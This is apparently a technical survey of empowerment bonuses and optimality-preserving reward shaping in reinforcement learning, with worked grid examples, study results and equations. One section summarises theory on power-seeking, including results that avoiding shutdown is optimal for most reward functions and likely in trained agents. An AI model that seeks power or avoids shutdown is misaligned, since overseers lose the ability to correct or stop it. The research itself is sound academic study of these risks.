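The built-in term causes some task loss at every weight β, but the loss grows gradually with β and is negligible when β is small. At β = 0.01, the agent enters the workshop about once in 22,000 episodes. The information at each step lies between 0 and log |A|, so the argument that limits the loss from a bonus also applies here, and the task loss is at most β log |A|/(1 − γ). At β = 0.1, this bound is 1.39 and the actual loss is 0.36. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same dependence when it reduces the entropy weight during training, so that the regularised objective approaches the original one.

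### Grid worlds and simulated robots

Leibfried and colleagues first tested their value iteration on a 16-by-16 grid with a reward of 2 at a goal in the lower left. The agent could move in eight directions or stay put, and γ was 0.95. With the task reward alone, values were highest near the goal. With empowerment alone, they were highest in the upper right, where the agent could reach the most cells, and lowest near corners and dead ends. On a second, very noisy grid, empowerment alone gave the goal a low value because reaching it ended the episode. These grids confirm that the method computes what it should, but the value maps show combined values rather than the task return that the agent gives up at intermediate weights.

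The main experiments used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with neural networks for the policy, the values, the observer's guess and the transition model. The empowered actor-critic (EAC) implements the first scheme. The second, which the paper calls actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment (ACIE), trains an empowerment-only version of EAC alongside SAC and adds the information from that version's current policy to SAC's reward, instead of computing the bonus beforehand. The experiments compared both with three standard algorithms, plain SAC, PPO and DDPG, using ten random seeds per run. The task reward had a weight of 10 and the information term 0.1, which were chosen after initial trials on two of the environments.

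Both methods learned faster at the start than the baselines on three pendulum tasks. EAC also sped up early learning in Ant, a four-legged robot, and ACIE helped SAC in Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Humanoid, a two-legged one. In final performance, EAC beat PPO and DDPG on every task except Hopper but did not consistently beat SAC, and the ACIE bonus did not always help SAC. Leibfried and colleagues explain that a task may give high rewards in states with little empowerment, so the reward and empowerment signals partly conflict. They suggest that changing the balance between the two during training is the most promising way to improve final performance.

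The paper's main plots show the best average score each agent had reached *so far*, so a curve stays at its peak even if the agent later deteriorates. These plots are suited to comparing how soon agents reach a given score, but they can hide a poor final policy. The paper also reports the raw scores, which are the ones to use for judging the final policy.

The comparison with SAC is also limited because SAC already has an entropy bonus. It tests one information term against another and does not show how either compares with no such term. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that entropy bonuses can improve exploration and smooth the optimisation problem, but argues that they can also make agents converge to suboptimal policies in complex control tasks. It cites several robotics studies in which SAC found worse solutions than PPO. A method that matches SAC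 on such a task may therefore still fall short of the task optimum.

### Learning speed when rewards are sparse

The robot tasks give frequent rewards, but designers most want an intrinsic reward when task rewards are rare. Lidayan and colleagues offer a reason why empowerment might help in that case. They classify intrinsic rewards by the information they provide to an agent that doesn't yet know its environment. An entropy bonus encourages the agent to gather information by trying more actions, but if the bonus is too large, the agent acts almost randomly and seldom reaches interesting new states. In their classification, empowerment encourages information gathering and also steers the agent away from states it would otherwise overrate.

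In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), Massari, Biehl and colleagues tested the idea in three MiniGrid environments, which are small grid worlds with doors and keys. The agent's only reward from the environment was 1 for reaching a goal or picking up a ball, which ended the episode. They trained two networks to predict the next observation, one with the agent's action as input and one without it. The intrinsic reward was the amount by which knowing the action reduced the prediction loss. This is a proxy for the information that the agent's actions carry about the next observation, and it corresponds to a lower bound on empowerment only under several stated assumptions. For comparison, they trained a standard actor-critic with no intrinsic reward and another with a novelty reward.

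They ran each agent ten times per environment and recorded how many steps it took for the average reward over eight episodes to reach 1. They counted a run that never reached 1 as ten million steps.

| Environment | No intrinsic reward | Novelty reward | Empowerment proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| DoorKey | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| KeyCorridor | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

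The empowerment proxy helped greatly in MultiRoom, although novelty was twice as fast there. In DoorKey it made no significant difference. In KeyCorridor it was the fastest, but the evidence that it beat no intrinsic reward is weak. Massari and colleagues used one-sided tests and chose the direction after looking at the learning curves. Their p-value for this comparison was 0.041, and a two-sided test would double it to 0.082, above their threshold of 0.05. Their measure also captures only how soon an agent first succeeds reliably. An agent that took a long detour before reaching the goal would still earn a reward of 1, so the measure cannot detect the kind of delay that reduces task return in the workshop.

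### How far ahead empowerment looks

Leibfried and colleagues measure information one step ahead and use the discounted sum over time to account for the more distant future. They report that this still gives high values to states from which many others can be reached. The alternative is to measure empowerment over sequences of n actions, in which case the choice of n determines whether the term distinguishes between states.

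Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, show how the guidance from empowerment depends on its horizon, using a grid with five actions. In a deterministic grid, n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach in n steps. Over a few steps, this number is larger in open areas than in confined ones. Over 32 steps, the agent could reach most cells from anywhere, so empowerment was nearly uniform and gave almost no guidance. They propose *discounted empowerment*, which sums the empowerment for every horizon from one step to the length of the episode, weighting each successive horizon by another factor of λ. Learning speed depended strongly on n but hardly at all on λ, which they set to 0.95 throughout.

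The agent first learned to maximise empowerment in pre-training, with no task, and then trained on the task reward alone. Because the second stage leaves the task objective unchanged, empowerment can affect where that training starts and how quickly it proceeds, but not which policies are optimal. The simpler agents were fine-tuned separately for every possible goal, with 835 runs per algorithm.

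The benefit depended on the algorithm. Pre-training gave clear gains with REINFORCE, a basic method that adjusts the policy directly from sampled returns, and somewhat smaller gains with an actor-critic, which also learns a value function. With PPO it didn't clearly help, but it did no harm. With DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate action values, pre-trained agents learned faster and achieved better final results. Schneider and colleagues suspect that empowerment stabilises learning, which would explain why it adds less to algorithms that already have ways to reduce noise in their updates. The baseline agents were trained from scratch, so part of the gain may come from pre-training in the same grid rather than from empowerment.

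They also compared two kinds of pre-trained policy, one for each way of raising the information term. The first chose actions to transmit as much information as possible in each state, without seeking out better-connected states. The second travelled to states with high empowerment. Both made REINFORCE learn faster than starting from scratch, and the second did better.

### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

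Schneider and colleagues could compute empowerment exactly because their grid was small. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimate it for simulated robots from recordings of past behaviour alone. Their method learns 50 skills that lead to futures that are as easy to tell apart as possible, and measures how much the choice of skill reveals about a later state. They then freeze the estimate and use it to guide exploration in OGBench, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot must reach a specified goal.

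The estimates show how a task can require an agent to give up control. When a robot arm picks up a cube, empowerment rises as the gripper approaches and grasps it, then falls while the arm carries it, because the gripper has to stay closed. When a four-legged robot kicks a ball, empowerment drops as the ball rolls out of reach. Both tasks reward the robot for moving the object to a new place, which may require the very moves that lower empowerment.

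Garg and colleagues note that a plain bonus could keep the agent from leaving high-empowerment states. They instead train a network to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere along a trajectory, including before the current step, and reward actions for which that prediction is high. The agent can then leave a well-connected state without penalty. In a simplified version for the workshop, suppose the agent receives a single bonus of β times the episode's highest empowerment in bits. Finishing at once returns 1 + β and stopping at one bench returns 0.9 + 2β, so the agent will make one stop if β is above 0.1. A second stop takes more time and adds no reward, so the agent loses at most 0.1 in task return, whereas a plain bonus can make it lose the entire task return. Garg and colleagues also reduced the empowerment term's weight linearly to zero by the halfway point of training, because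 this worked better than keeping it constant. The agent keeps a separate entropy term during the second half.

They tested nine combinations of task and dataset with five seeds each. Adding the empowerment term to the base algorithm gave faster learning and higher success rates on five of them, and about the same results on the other four. Adding it to random network distillation, a novelty bonus, also gave better results than the bonus alone in the cube task and two mazes. An agent counted as successful if it reached the goal within a limit of 200 to 1,000 steps, so a detour that left enough time to finish would not lower these scores either.

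For each combination, they tried weights of 3, 10 and 30 and reported the best. The base algorithm had no such weight to tune, so the empowerment term has some advantage in the comparison and is less likely to appear harmful. The weight mattered in the cube task, where 10 worked best on one dataset and 3 was barely better than no bonus. On one of the maze datasets, all three weights helped.

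## When the term draws the agent to tools instead of the goal

In the workshop, the empowerment bonus keeps the agent at the benches because each bench has many exits. A tool can attract the agent more than a bench does, because the agent can carry the tool and collect the extra bonus wherever it goes.

Suppose an agent can reach n different states in one move. It then picks up a device with m settings and can choose any setting as it moves. If the device doesn't interfere with its movement, the agent can now reach n × m states. Empowerment is a logarithm, so the product becomes a sum:

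log₂(n × m) = log₂ n + log₂ m.

The device adds log₂ m bits in every state where the agent holds it. Controlling an on/off lamp adds 1 bit, and controlling a dimmer with 16 levels adds 4. These numbers are the same whether or not the task depends on the light.

### A remote control beside the route

An agent stands 5 moves from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and every state on the way has four distinct next states, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. A remote control for a lamp lies off the route. Fetching it lengthens the trip to 7 moves, and the agent holds it from the second move on. The agent can then turn the lamp on or off as it moves, which raises its empowerment to 3 bits. The lamp doesn't affect the task reward.

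On the direct route, the reward comes with the fifth move and is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656, compared with 0.9⁶ = 0.531 on the detour. The task optimum is therefore to go straight to the goal. Fetching the remote loses 0.125, or 19 per cent of the best return.

The empowerment bonus βE(s) is larger for the detour than for the direct route. An agent that goes straight collects 2 bits in each of five states, for a discounted total of 8.19β. An agent that takes the detour collects 2 bits in each of two states and 3 bits in each of five, for 13.75β. An agent that fetches the remote and never finishes collects 28.1β.

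| Behaviour | Task return | Total at β = 0.02 | Total at β = 0.03 | Total at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0.656 | 0.820 | 0.902 | 0.984 |
| Fetch the remote, then finish | 0.531 | 0.806 | 0.944 | 1.081 |
| Fetch the remote and never finish | 0 | 0.562 | 0.843 | 1.124 |

The agent goes straight to the goal when β is below about 0.022. Between that value and 1/27 (about 0.037), it fetches the useless remote before finishing. Above 1/27, it never finishes.

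Here, unlike in the original workshop, a middle range of weights makes the agent take a short detour and then finish, because the first detour brings a lasting gain that a second one can't repeat. A designer who tracks only the success rate could easily miss this detour, since the agent still reaches the goal in every episode.

The remote also lowers the weight at which the agent stops finishing. Without the remote, the agent would go straight to the goal for any β below 1/18, as in the workshop. A weight of 0.05 is therefore harmless until someone leaves a remote in the environment, and then the agent never finishes. Replacing the lamp with a 16-level dimmer lowers the two thresholds to about 0.008 and 0.019. A designer who tunes the weight in one environment can't assume it will stay safe when new objects appear.

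The bonus depends only on the control available, so the agent may carry the remote all the way to the goal without ever switching on the lamp.

### A key to the only door

Now suppose a locked door blocks the direct route and the object off to the side is its key. The 7-move trip becomes the shortest way to the goal, so the task optimum is to fetch the key and finish. If the key also raises empowerment to 3 bits, the bonuses are the same as before, and the agent follows the task optimum for every β up to 1/27. It also gets a learning signal when it picks up the key on its second move, while the task reward comes only after all seven moves.

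The bonus is the same for the key and the remote, so distinguishing them requires knowledge of the task. Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of an agent's situation into the value of the information it has gathered and the *value of opportunity*, which is the return the agent could expect from its physical state if it had learned nothing since the start. The key raises the value of opportunity, but the remote raises neither value because holding it doesn't bring the goal closer and experimenting with the lamp reveals nothing useful. On their account, added rewards mislead an agent when they align poorly with these values.

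Assuming that the key adds as much empowerment as the remote favors the key. In the grid maze with five actions, a key affects the next state only in the cell beside the door, where it raises the number of distinct next states from 4 to 5, a gain of 0.32 bits. The remote doubles the number in every cell, a gain of 1 bit. On a one-step measure, the useless remote therefore earns a larger bonus than the necessary key, and earns it in more cells.

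Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, calculated how the value of a key depends on what counts as an action. They define its empowerment gain as

E(s with the key) − E(s without the key),

where the two states are otherwise identical. They calculated this gain for every cell of a small grid with a door. When they measured empowerment over three single moves, the gain was limited to the area around the door. They then treated each complete plan for reaching a goal as one action. Without the key, the agent could carry out only one such plan, so it had no choice to make and zero empowerment. With the key it had several, and the gain extended over the whole grid.

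Ringstrom and Schrater propose this gain as a way for an agent to judge a key's value without a reward function. In their example, they calculate the gain from a known model with no task reward, and they do not compare behaviour with and without the term. The same subtraction would also give the remote a positive value if the agent had plans for setting the lamp.

### Stairs, bridges and shelters without a task

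Several researchers have trained or simulated agents that pursue empowerment alone. Their results show which behaviour the term favours, but they can't show how much it reduces task return, because these agents had no task reward.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put an agent in a small world of cubic blocks inspired by *Minecraft*. The agent could move, pick up one neighbouring block at a time, and place or destroy the block it carried. Before each turn, it used a perfect model of the world to estimate its empowerment after each of its twelve possible actions. For each action, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different locations where they ended. It then took the action with the highest count.

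In their first experiment, they gave this same rule to three kinds of agent. A climbing agent, which could step up by one block, dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent removed blocks from the middle of the world, since they only got in its way. Each of these two agents had more empowerment in the world it produced than the other would have had there.

The third agent could neither fly nor climb, and it usually stayed where it was. If it dug down, it could not get out again, but the places below counted as reachable as long as it stayed on the surface, so it kept the option of digging by not using it. An empowerment bonus could likewise encourage an agent to keep a single-use key even if the task required it to open the door. Salge and colleagues point to a proposed measure of "sustainable empowerment" that counts only the states from which the agent could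 return.

In the next experiment, a stream of lava separated the agent from the larger part of its world. Touching the lava killed the agent, after which it could no longer move. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed, without having planned to build a bridge. Picking up the block was already an improvement, because some of the simulated sequences then placed it over the lava and crossed.

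In the last experiment, lava spread across the surface. Some agents built an island, others dug a cave and sealed the entrance, and a few stopped the flow with dams and trenches. No agent died in about 50 trials. Salge and colleagues accept that a penalty for touching lava would also teach an agent to avoid it, but they argue that empowerment has the advantage of also producing the cave and the bridge without a separate reward for each.

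Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used neural networks to estimate empowerment. One network learns to infer the agent's actions from where it ended up, and empowerment is high when the network can do this successfully. They demonstrated the method in small simulated scenes, including a room with a key and a door, a corridor where the agent placed bricks to hold back lava, and a chase where it had to evade a predator. Again, the agent had no separate task to complete.

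Ji and colleagues reimplemented this method to compare it with their own in larger robot simulations. The reimplementation was unstable in training, and its agents barely moved in the tests with a four-legged robot. The early scenes therefore illustrate what empowerment favours in a small world, but they don't show that an agent can learn to maximise it in a large one.

### Gathering resources in Crafter

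The Crafter experiments of Ji and colleagues are the largest test of this kind. The agents again had no task reward, and their training combined two policies. One learned a range of skills, meaning behaviours an observer could tell apart by their outcomes. The more distinguishable skills the agent could carry out from a state, the higher its estimated empowerment there. The other policy learned to reach states where this estimate was high. In each episode, the empowerment-seeking policy acted for 100 steps, and then a randomly chosen skill took over for up to 900.

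After a billion steps of training, the agents completed 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode. The previous best for an agent trained for as long on intrinsic rewards alone was about 5.5. In one episode, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Switching to different skills from that point led it to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, mine stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy. Early in training, the agents also built what the paper calls a "house" out of plants and crafting tables to defend against enemies. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

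The achievement count is weak evidence that empowerment itself was responsible. In one variant, Ji and colleagues left out a correction that keeps the skill values a valid lower bound on empowerment. That variant still completed more than 9 achievements, although its values no longer estimated empowerment. The evidence for the houses consists of selected episodes, at least one from each of five training runs. Many of the achievements are also for gathering or making things, which the empowerment term already encourages, so the score can't be used to measure how much gathering wood hurts performance when the task doesn't need any.

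The switch after 100 steps also matters because the experimenters imposed it. Ji and colleagues describe the first phase as accruing empowerment and the second as spending it. In a simulation with a robot gripper and three cubes, the empowerment-seeking policy moved the gripper to the cubes and stayed there, and only the second policy knocked the cubes around. An agent with an ordinary empowerment bonus has no scheduled switch, so it may keep gathering or holding indefinitely.

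Some earlier experiments included a task reward, among them the DoorKey test of Massari and colleagues. But the agent needed the key in that test, so the test could show only whether the term helped it find a useful tool. To measure the harm, an experimenter would have to add a tool that the task doesn't need and that lowers the task return if the agent fetches it, then compare task returns with and without the term. None of the studies described here did this.

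### Which variables count

An empowerment-seeking agent treats different things as tools depending on which parts of the state the designer includes in the measure. Ji and colleagues showed this with a four-legged robot and a ball in a walled arena. When they measured empowerment over all 42 state variables, including the robot's position and joint angles, the robot moved to the centre of the arena, where it had space in every direction. It went to the ball when they measured empowerment over the ball's position alone.

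In Crafter, the empowerment term counted only control over the inventory, because control over health would include the ability to lower it. An agent able to set a ten-level health bar to any value would gain 3.3 bits, more than it would get from three lamp remotes. The agents learned to protect themselves even though health didn't count, because a dead agent can't control its inventory.

A designer can use the same choice to make the remote control harmless, by measuring empowerment over position alone. The lamp then doesn't count, and every state has 2 bits of empowerment with or without the remote. The agent goes straight to the goal for any β below 1/18. A key still raises empowerment over a long enough horizon, because it lets the agent reach new positions. Salge and colleagues counted only location, which is why their agents built structures that helped them move.

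This solution works because the designer knows that the goal is a place. If the task were to light the lamp, measuring position alone would remove the pull towards the one tool the agent needs. A designer who selects empowerment's variables to suit a task is adding task knowledge, although researchers often present empowerment as independent of the task. When the designer understands the task poorly, there is no obvious way to choose the variables.

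Including too much detail causes another problem. In continuous environments, a robot can produce many distinguishable outcomes with tiny movements, and so get a high empowerment estimate without doing anything useful. Ji and colleagues therefore added random noise to the states when training the network that identifies skills, so that differences smaller than the noise would not count. Choosing the noise level is a further judgement about which outcomes matter.

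### Toys and tools for later

Belikov (2026) argues in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that an empowerment-driven agent can become stuck on a switch with many settings, much as some people become hooked on computer games. The switch is easy to operate and responds immediately and predictably. He also describes a robot that can maximise the information in its actions by writing random symbols in a notebook.

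With the notebook, this pull can become strong over longer horizons. In ten steps on an open grid, an agent can reach 221 cells, which gives 7.8 bits. If it instead writes one of 26 letters at each step, it can produce 26¹⁰ different pages, or 47 bits. The number of reachable cells grows roughly with the square of the horizon, while the number of possible pages multiplies by 26 with every step. A longer horizon helps the agent recognise the value of a distant key, but it also increases the value of any object that can store a record of the agent's actions.

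Belikov doubts that changes to the agent can solve this problem and proposes limits in its environment instead. In his scheme, every action uses energy, and an agent with too little energy loses precise control of its movements. Its empowerment then falls, so it has a reason to leave the switch and recharge. Other agents could also disturb it or compete for the same object. These are proposals for experiments, and they would not necessarily bring the agent back to its task. If there were a charging point next to the lamp, for example, the agent could alternate between the two forever. The energy limit would help only if the agent had to make progress on its task to recharge.

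There is also a good argument for letting agents acquire control before they have a use for it. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, give the example of someone who discovers that moving a stick moves the objects it touches, and who can later use the stick to pull in something out of reach. Infants seem to learn to use sticks this way. Yiu and colleagues see it as an advantage that empowerment favours controllable relationships even when their outcomes bring no reward, because these relationships are the most likely to be useful for many future goals.

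Their argument applies best to an agent that will face many unknown tasks. The remote control doesn't help the agent reach the goal, but it would be useful if the next task were to light the lamp. If the designer cares about those later tasks, the task reward is incomplete because it doesn't reward the agent for preparing for them. The 0.125 reduction is a real loss only if reaching the goal quickly is all that matters.

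### Keeping options open without an added term

An agent may also collect tools and preserve its options when no part of its reward refers to control. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved that this is optimal for most reward functions in certain environments. They measure the power of a state by the return that an optimal agent could obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions:

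POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for the current state, subtracted because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front rescales the remainder to an average reward per step.

In a variant of the workshop example, suppose that G no longer ends the episode but is a place where the agent stays forever. Each of the three benches and G gives its own reward at every step, and γ is very close to 1. The best policy is then to settle in whichever of the four places has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among them. In 18, the highest reward is at a bench, so the agent should enter the workshop. In the other 6, it is at G. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the power of a bench is 4/5, the expected value of the highest of the four rewards. The power of G is only 1/2, the expected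 value of a single reward, because an agent at G cannot leave.

The general proof relies on this kind of symmetry. Swapping the rewards of G and B1 turns every task in which G is best into one in which B1 is best. If the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues apply this to agents that someone can shut down. Shutdown leaves the agent with few possible futures, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

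An empowerment bonus makes the agent value control in every task, whereas this theorem concerns how many tasks make control useful. Without a bonus, the agent in the remote-control example goes straight to its goal. If the designer instead drew a random reward for every combination of position and lamp setting, the best combination would have the lamp on in half of all tasks. With γ close to 1, the agent would then have a task-related reason to fetch the remote.

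The theorem also covers only finite environments that the agent can fully observe, rewards that depend on states, and exactly optimal policies. "Most reward functions" means most rearrangements of the rewards over states, all counted equally. Designers don't choose rewards that way, so the result doesn't give the probability that a particular trained agent will seek power.

Later work relaxed or challenged these assumptions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the argument to decision procedures that are not optimal, if changing their parameters can direct them towards different outcomes. In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) showed, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent that learns one of the goals consistent with its training rewards is still likely to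 avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory and reached a more limited conclusion. He found that an agent with randomly selected desires tends to favour choices that leave it more choices later, but he did not find a similar tendency to acquire resources. He concluded that the tendencies he found give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe from highly capable machines.

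When a designer has one fixed task, removing the bias of an empowerment term doesn't remove every reason for the agent to seek control. Using empowerment as a potential instead of a bonus would make the direct route the best policy again in the remote-control example, but the agent would still fetch a key it needed to reach the goal.

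## Converting an intrinsic reward so that it preserves the optimum

A designer who has calculated E(s) for every state can use βE as a potential, and the 1999 shaping theorem then guarantees that the task optimum is preserved. The theorem assumes that each state has one fixed potential, which most intrinsic rewards don't provide. A count-based bonus for a state shrinks with each visit, so it depends on where the agent has already been. A prediction bonus depends on the weights of a neural network, which depend on everything the agent has done since training began. The 2015 method for turning any reward into a potential has an error in its proof, but it wouldn't solve this problem even without the error. It has to learn a potential that settles on fixed values, which Forbes and colleagues point out can't be expected when the intrinsic reward keeps changing.

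The noisy-TV problem arises from this kind of learned reward. *Curiosity*, a common prediction bonus, trains a model to predict features of the next state and rewards the agent in proportion to the model's error. That error never shrinks for a screen that shows a random image each time the agent presses a button, so the agent can collect the bonus there forever. Random network distillation (RND) is less vulnerable because it predicts features of the current state, so its error soon shrinks for a screen with only a few images. Lidayan and colleagues note that a screen with an endless supply of new images would still trap the agent. Forbes and colleagues mention an accidental case, in which the noisy graphics of the bushes in *Pokémon* caused the problem for an agent learning to play the game with a novelty reward.

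### Paying the reward and taking it back

Forbes and colleagues start from an identity that holds for any reward. Let Fₜ be the intrinsic reward at step t, and let Uₜ be the discounted sum of intrinsic rewards from step t to the end of the episode. Then

Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁.

With Φₜ = −Uₜ, the right-hand side becomes γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ. Any reward therefore has the potential form if the potential may depend on the future, so the form alone does not guarantee that the reward preserves the optimum. The sum telescopes to −Φ₀ = U₀, the whole intrinsic return, which depends on the agent's actions.

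Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), changes only the last step. In an episode of n steps, the agent receives Fₜ as usual until the last step, when it receives

−(F₀ + γF₁ + … + γⁿ⁻²Fₙ₋₂) / γⁿ⁻¹

instead. Discounted back to the start, this payment cancels all the earlier ones. The designer doesn't have to predict U₀, because by the last step the agent has already collected the rewards to be cancelled.

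In the proof, the intrinsic rewards from step t onward cancel those collected earlier. The intrinsic return for the rest of the episode is therefore −(F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁)/γᵗ, whatever the agent does next. This shifts the value of every available action by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The proof requires rewards to be "future-agnostic", meaning that Fₜ doesn't depend on actions after step t. Otherwise the agent could increase its remaining intrinsic return by choosing an action that lowers an earlier reward.

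In the workshop, suppose the intrinsic reward is the empowerment bonus βE(s). An agent that stops at one bench receives β at S and then −β/0.9 when it finishes, along with the task reward of 1. Its total return is 0.9, the same as its task return. The two returns are equal for any number of stops, but the final intrinsic reward quickly becomes large and negative. It is −34.5β after 10 stops and about −3,670β after 50. With β = 0.05, finishing after 50 stops gives an immediate reward of about −182, even though finishing is the right action.

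The workshop example also shows why every episode has to end. An agent that never leaves never has its bonuses subtracted, so its return is 19β, compared with 1 for finishing at once. Without a time limit, staying forever is therefore still optimal under PBIM when β is above 1/19. A time limit fixes this if the algorithm also subtracts the bonuses when time runs out.

Even when the guarantee holds, positive rewards followed by one large penalty can mislead an agent. Early in training, it may learn that states near the end of an episode are bad, although these are often the ones it most needs to explore. Forbes and colleagues propose a normalised version that subtracts the average intrinsic reward from each intrinsic reward before the last. The final reward then cancels these adjusted rewards and has an expected value of about zero.

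### Choosing when to cancel

Forbes and colleagues later generalised PBIM to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), in which the designer chooses when to cancel each reward. The number m(t, i) is the share of the reward from step i that the algorithm cancels at step t, and the agent receives

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ m(t, i) Fᵢ,

where the sum runs over all steps i up to and including t. The shares for each reward must add up to 1, and the algorithm may not cancel a reward before paying it. Dividing by γᵗ⁻ⁱ makes up for the discounting between payment and cancellation. Under these conditions, every reward that preserves the optimum through their potential condition can also be written in GRM form, and the reverse holds too.

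The experiments tested rules with a fixed delay D, under which the algorithm cancels each reward D steps after giving it, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. A delay of zero removes the intrinsic reward. A delay at least as long as the episode reproduces PBIM.

With a delay of one, the reward at most steps is Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ. If the empowerment bonus is for the state the agent arrives in, this reward equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with Φ = βE/γ, except at the first step, where a constant is missing. In the workshop, the agent receives 2β on entering, −0.22β for each further move between benches and −2.22β on finishing from a bench. Stopping once returns 2β + 0.9(1 − 2.22β) = 0.9, and staying forever returns zero. Unlike PBIM, this version doesn't require the episode to end.

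### DoorKey and Cliff Walking

In the main test, the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. It earned a reward of 1 at the goal and had at most 640 steps. The intrinsic reward was β/n for the nth visit in an episode to the same combination of position and key possession.

This bonus can reward an agent for standing still. Next to the goal, waiting one step reduces the task return by 1 − γ. With β = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the reduction is 0.005, but the second, third and fourth visits to the same cell earn bonuses of 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063, so the agent gains by waiting. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting one step loses 0.01 and earns only 0.0025, so the agent does better not to wait. Forbes and colleagues tested both settings and one in between.

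| Reward scheme | Steps per episode, β = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Steps per episode, β = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Training steps to converge, β = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intrinsic reward | 35.9 | did not converge | – |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM, not normalised | 37.1 | did not converge | – |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
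| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |
| GRM, delay 1, not normalised | 36.2 | 35.7 | 5.86 million |

With the stronger bonus, the plain-bonus agent took about two-thirds longer to reach the goal than the GRM agents. The agent with normalised PBIM learned much faster than the plain-bonus agent, but it took 51 steps when others needed fewer than 38. The guarantee covers the best policy for the shaped reward, which this agent had evidently not found. Without normalisation, the PBIM agent didn't learn to reach the goal.

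A delay of ten steps worked well with or without normalisation. With a delay of one, the agent usually receives each bonus in one cell and has it cancelled in a neighbouring cell with a similar bonus. The reward is then close to −(1 − γ)F/γ, a small penalty that grows with the bonus, so the agent tends to avoid the places the bonus should attract it to. Normalisation weakens this penalty but creates a small reward for staying where the bonus is below average.

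With the weaker bonus, normalised PBIM converged after 1.67 million training steps, the plain bonus after 1.46 million, and the agent without a bonus after 2.95 million. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easy settings the agent learns to ignore the bonus before it has finished solving the task. The reported spread is across 16 parallel copies of the environment rather than repeated training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

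Cliff Walking tests whether a conversion can neutralise a bonus that the agent doesn't need. The agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 moves away. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling and −1 for every other move. Plain Q-learning found the shortest path in about 500 episodes. With an RND bonus added directly, the agent needed about 4,000 episodes to reach similar returns, while the normalised conversions learned almost as fast as plain Q-learning. When Forbes and colleagues tested the final policies without random exploration, only plain Q-learning and the two one-step versions of GRM took the shortest path in all ten runs.

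In Forbes and colleagues' earlier paper, agents with plain RND or unnormalised PBIM never reached the goal in this environment. Both papers find that normalised PBIM prevents most of the harm, but they differ on how much harm the plain bonus does. Both also test a grid 50 cells long, where the goal is harder to find and a bonus might help. In the earlier paper, agents with PBIM earned significantly more than those with no bonus, although no agent learned a stable policy in the time allowed. In the later paper, all the methods, including Q-learning without a bonus, ended within about a step of each other.

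### Correcting only the rewards that mislead

PBIM and GRM remove all influence of the agent's choices on its expected intrinsic return, which is stricter than policy invariance requires. For example, adding a copy of the task reward doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged, but GRM would cancel the copy and lose the information it contains.

In 2025, Forbes and colleagues replaced this requirement with the two conditions that make up strict policy invariance, written in terms of combined values. Let V and Q be values computed from the task reward, and let Vᴵ and Qᴵ be the corresponding values for the intrinsic reward. When the agent otherwise follows a policy that is optimal for the task:

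- every action a that is suboptimal for the task must satisfy Q(s, a) + Qᴵ(s, a) < V(s) + Vᴵ(s);
- all task-optimal policies must have the same combined value V(s) + Vᴵ(s).

Their method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), checks these conditions at each step and changes the intrinsic reward F only if one of them fails. It computes the gap between following the policy and taking action a:

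g = [V(s) + Vᴵ(s)] − [Q(s, a) + F + γVᴵ(s′)].

If the action is worse for the task but g is smaller than a tiny margin ε, ADOPS lowers F until g equals ε. If the action is at least as good for the task but g is positive, ADOPS raises F until g is zero. Otherwise it leaves F unchanged.

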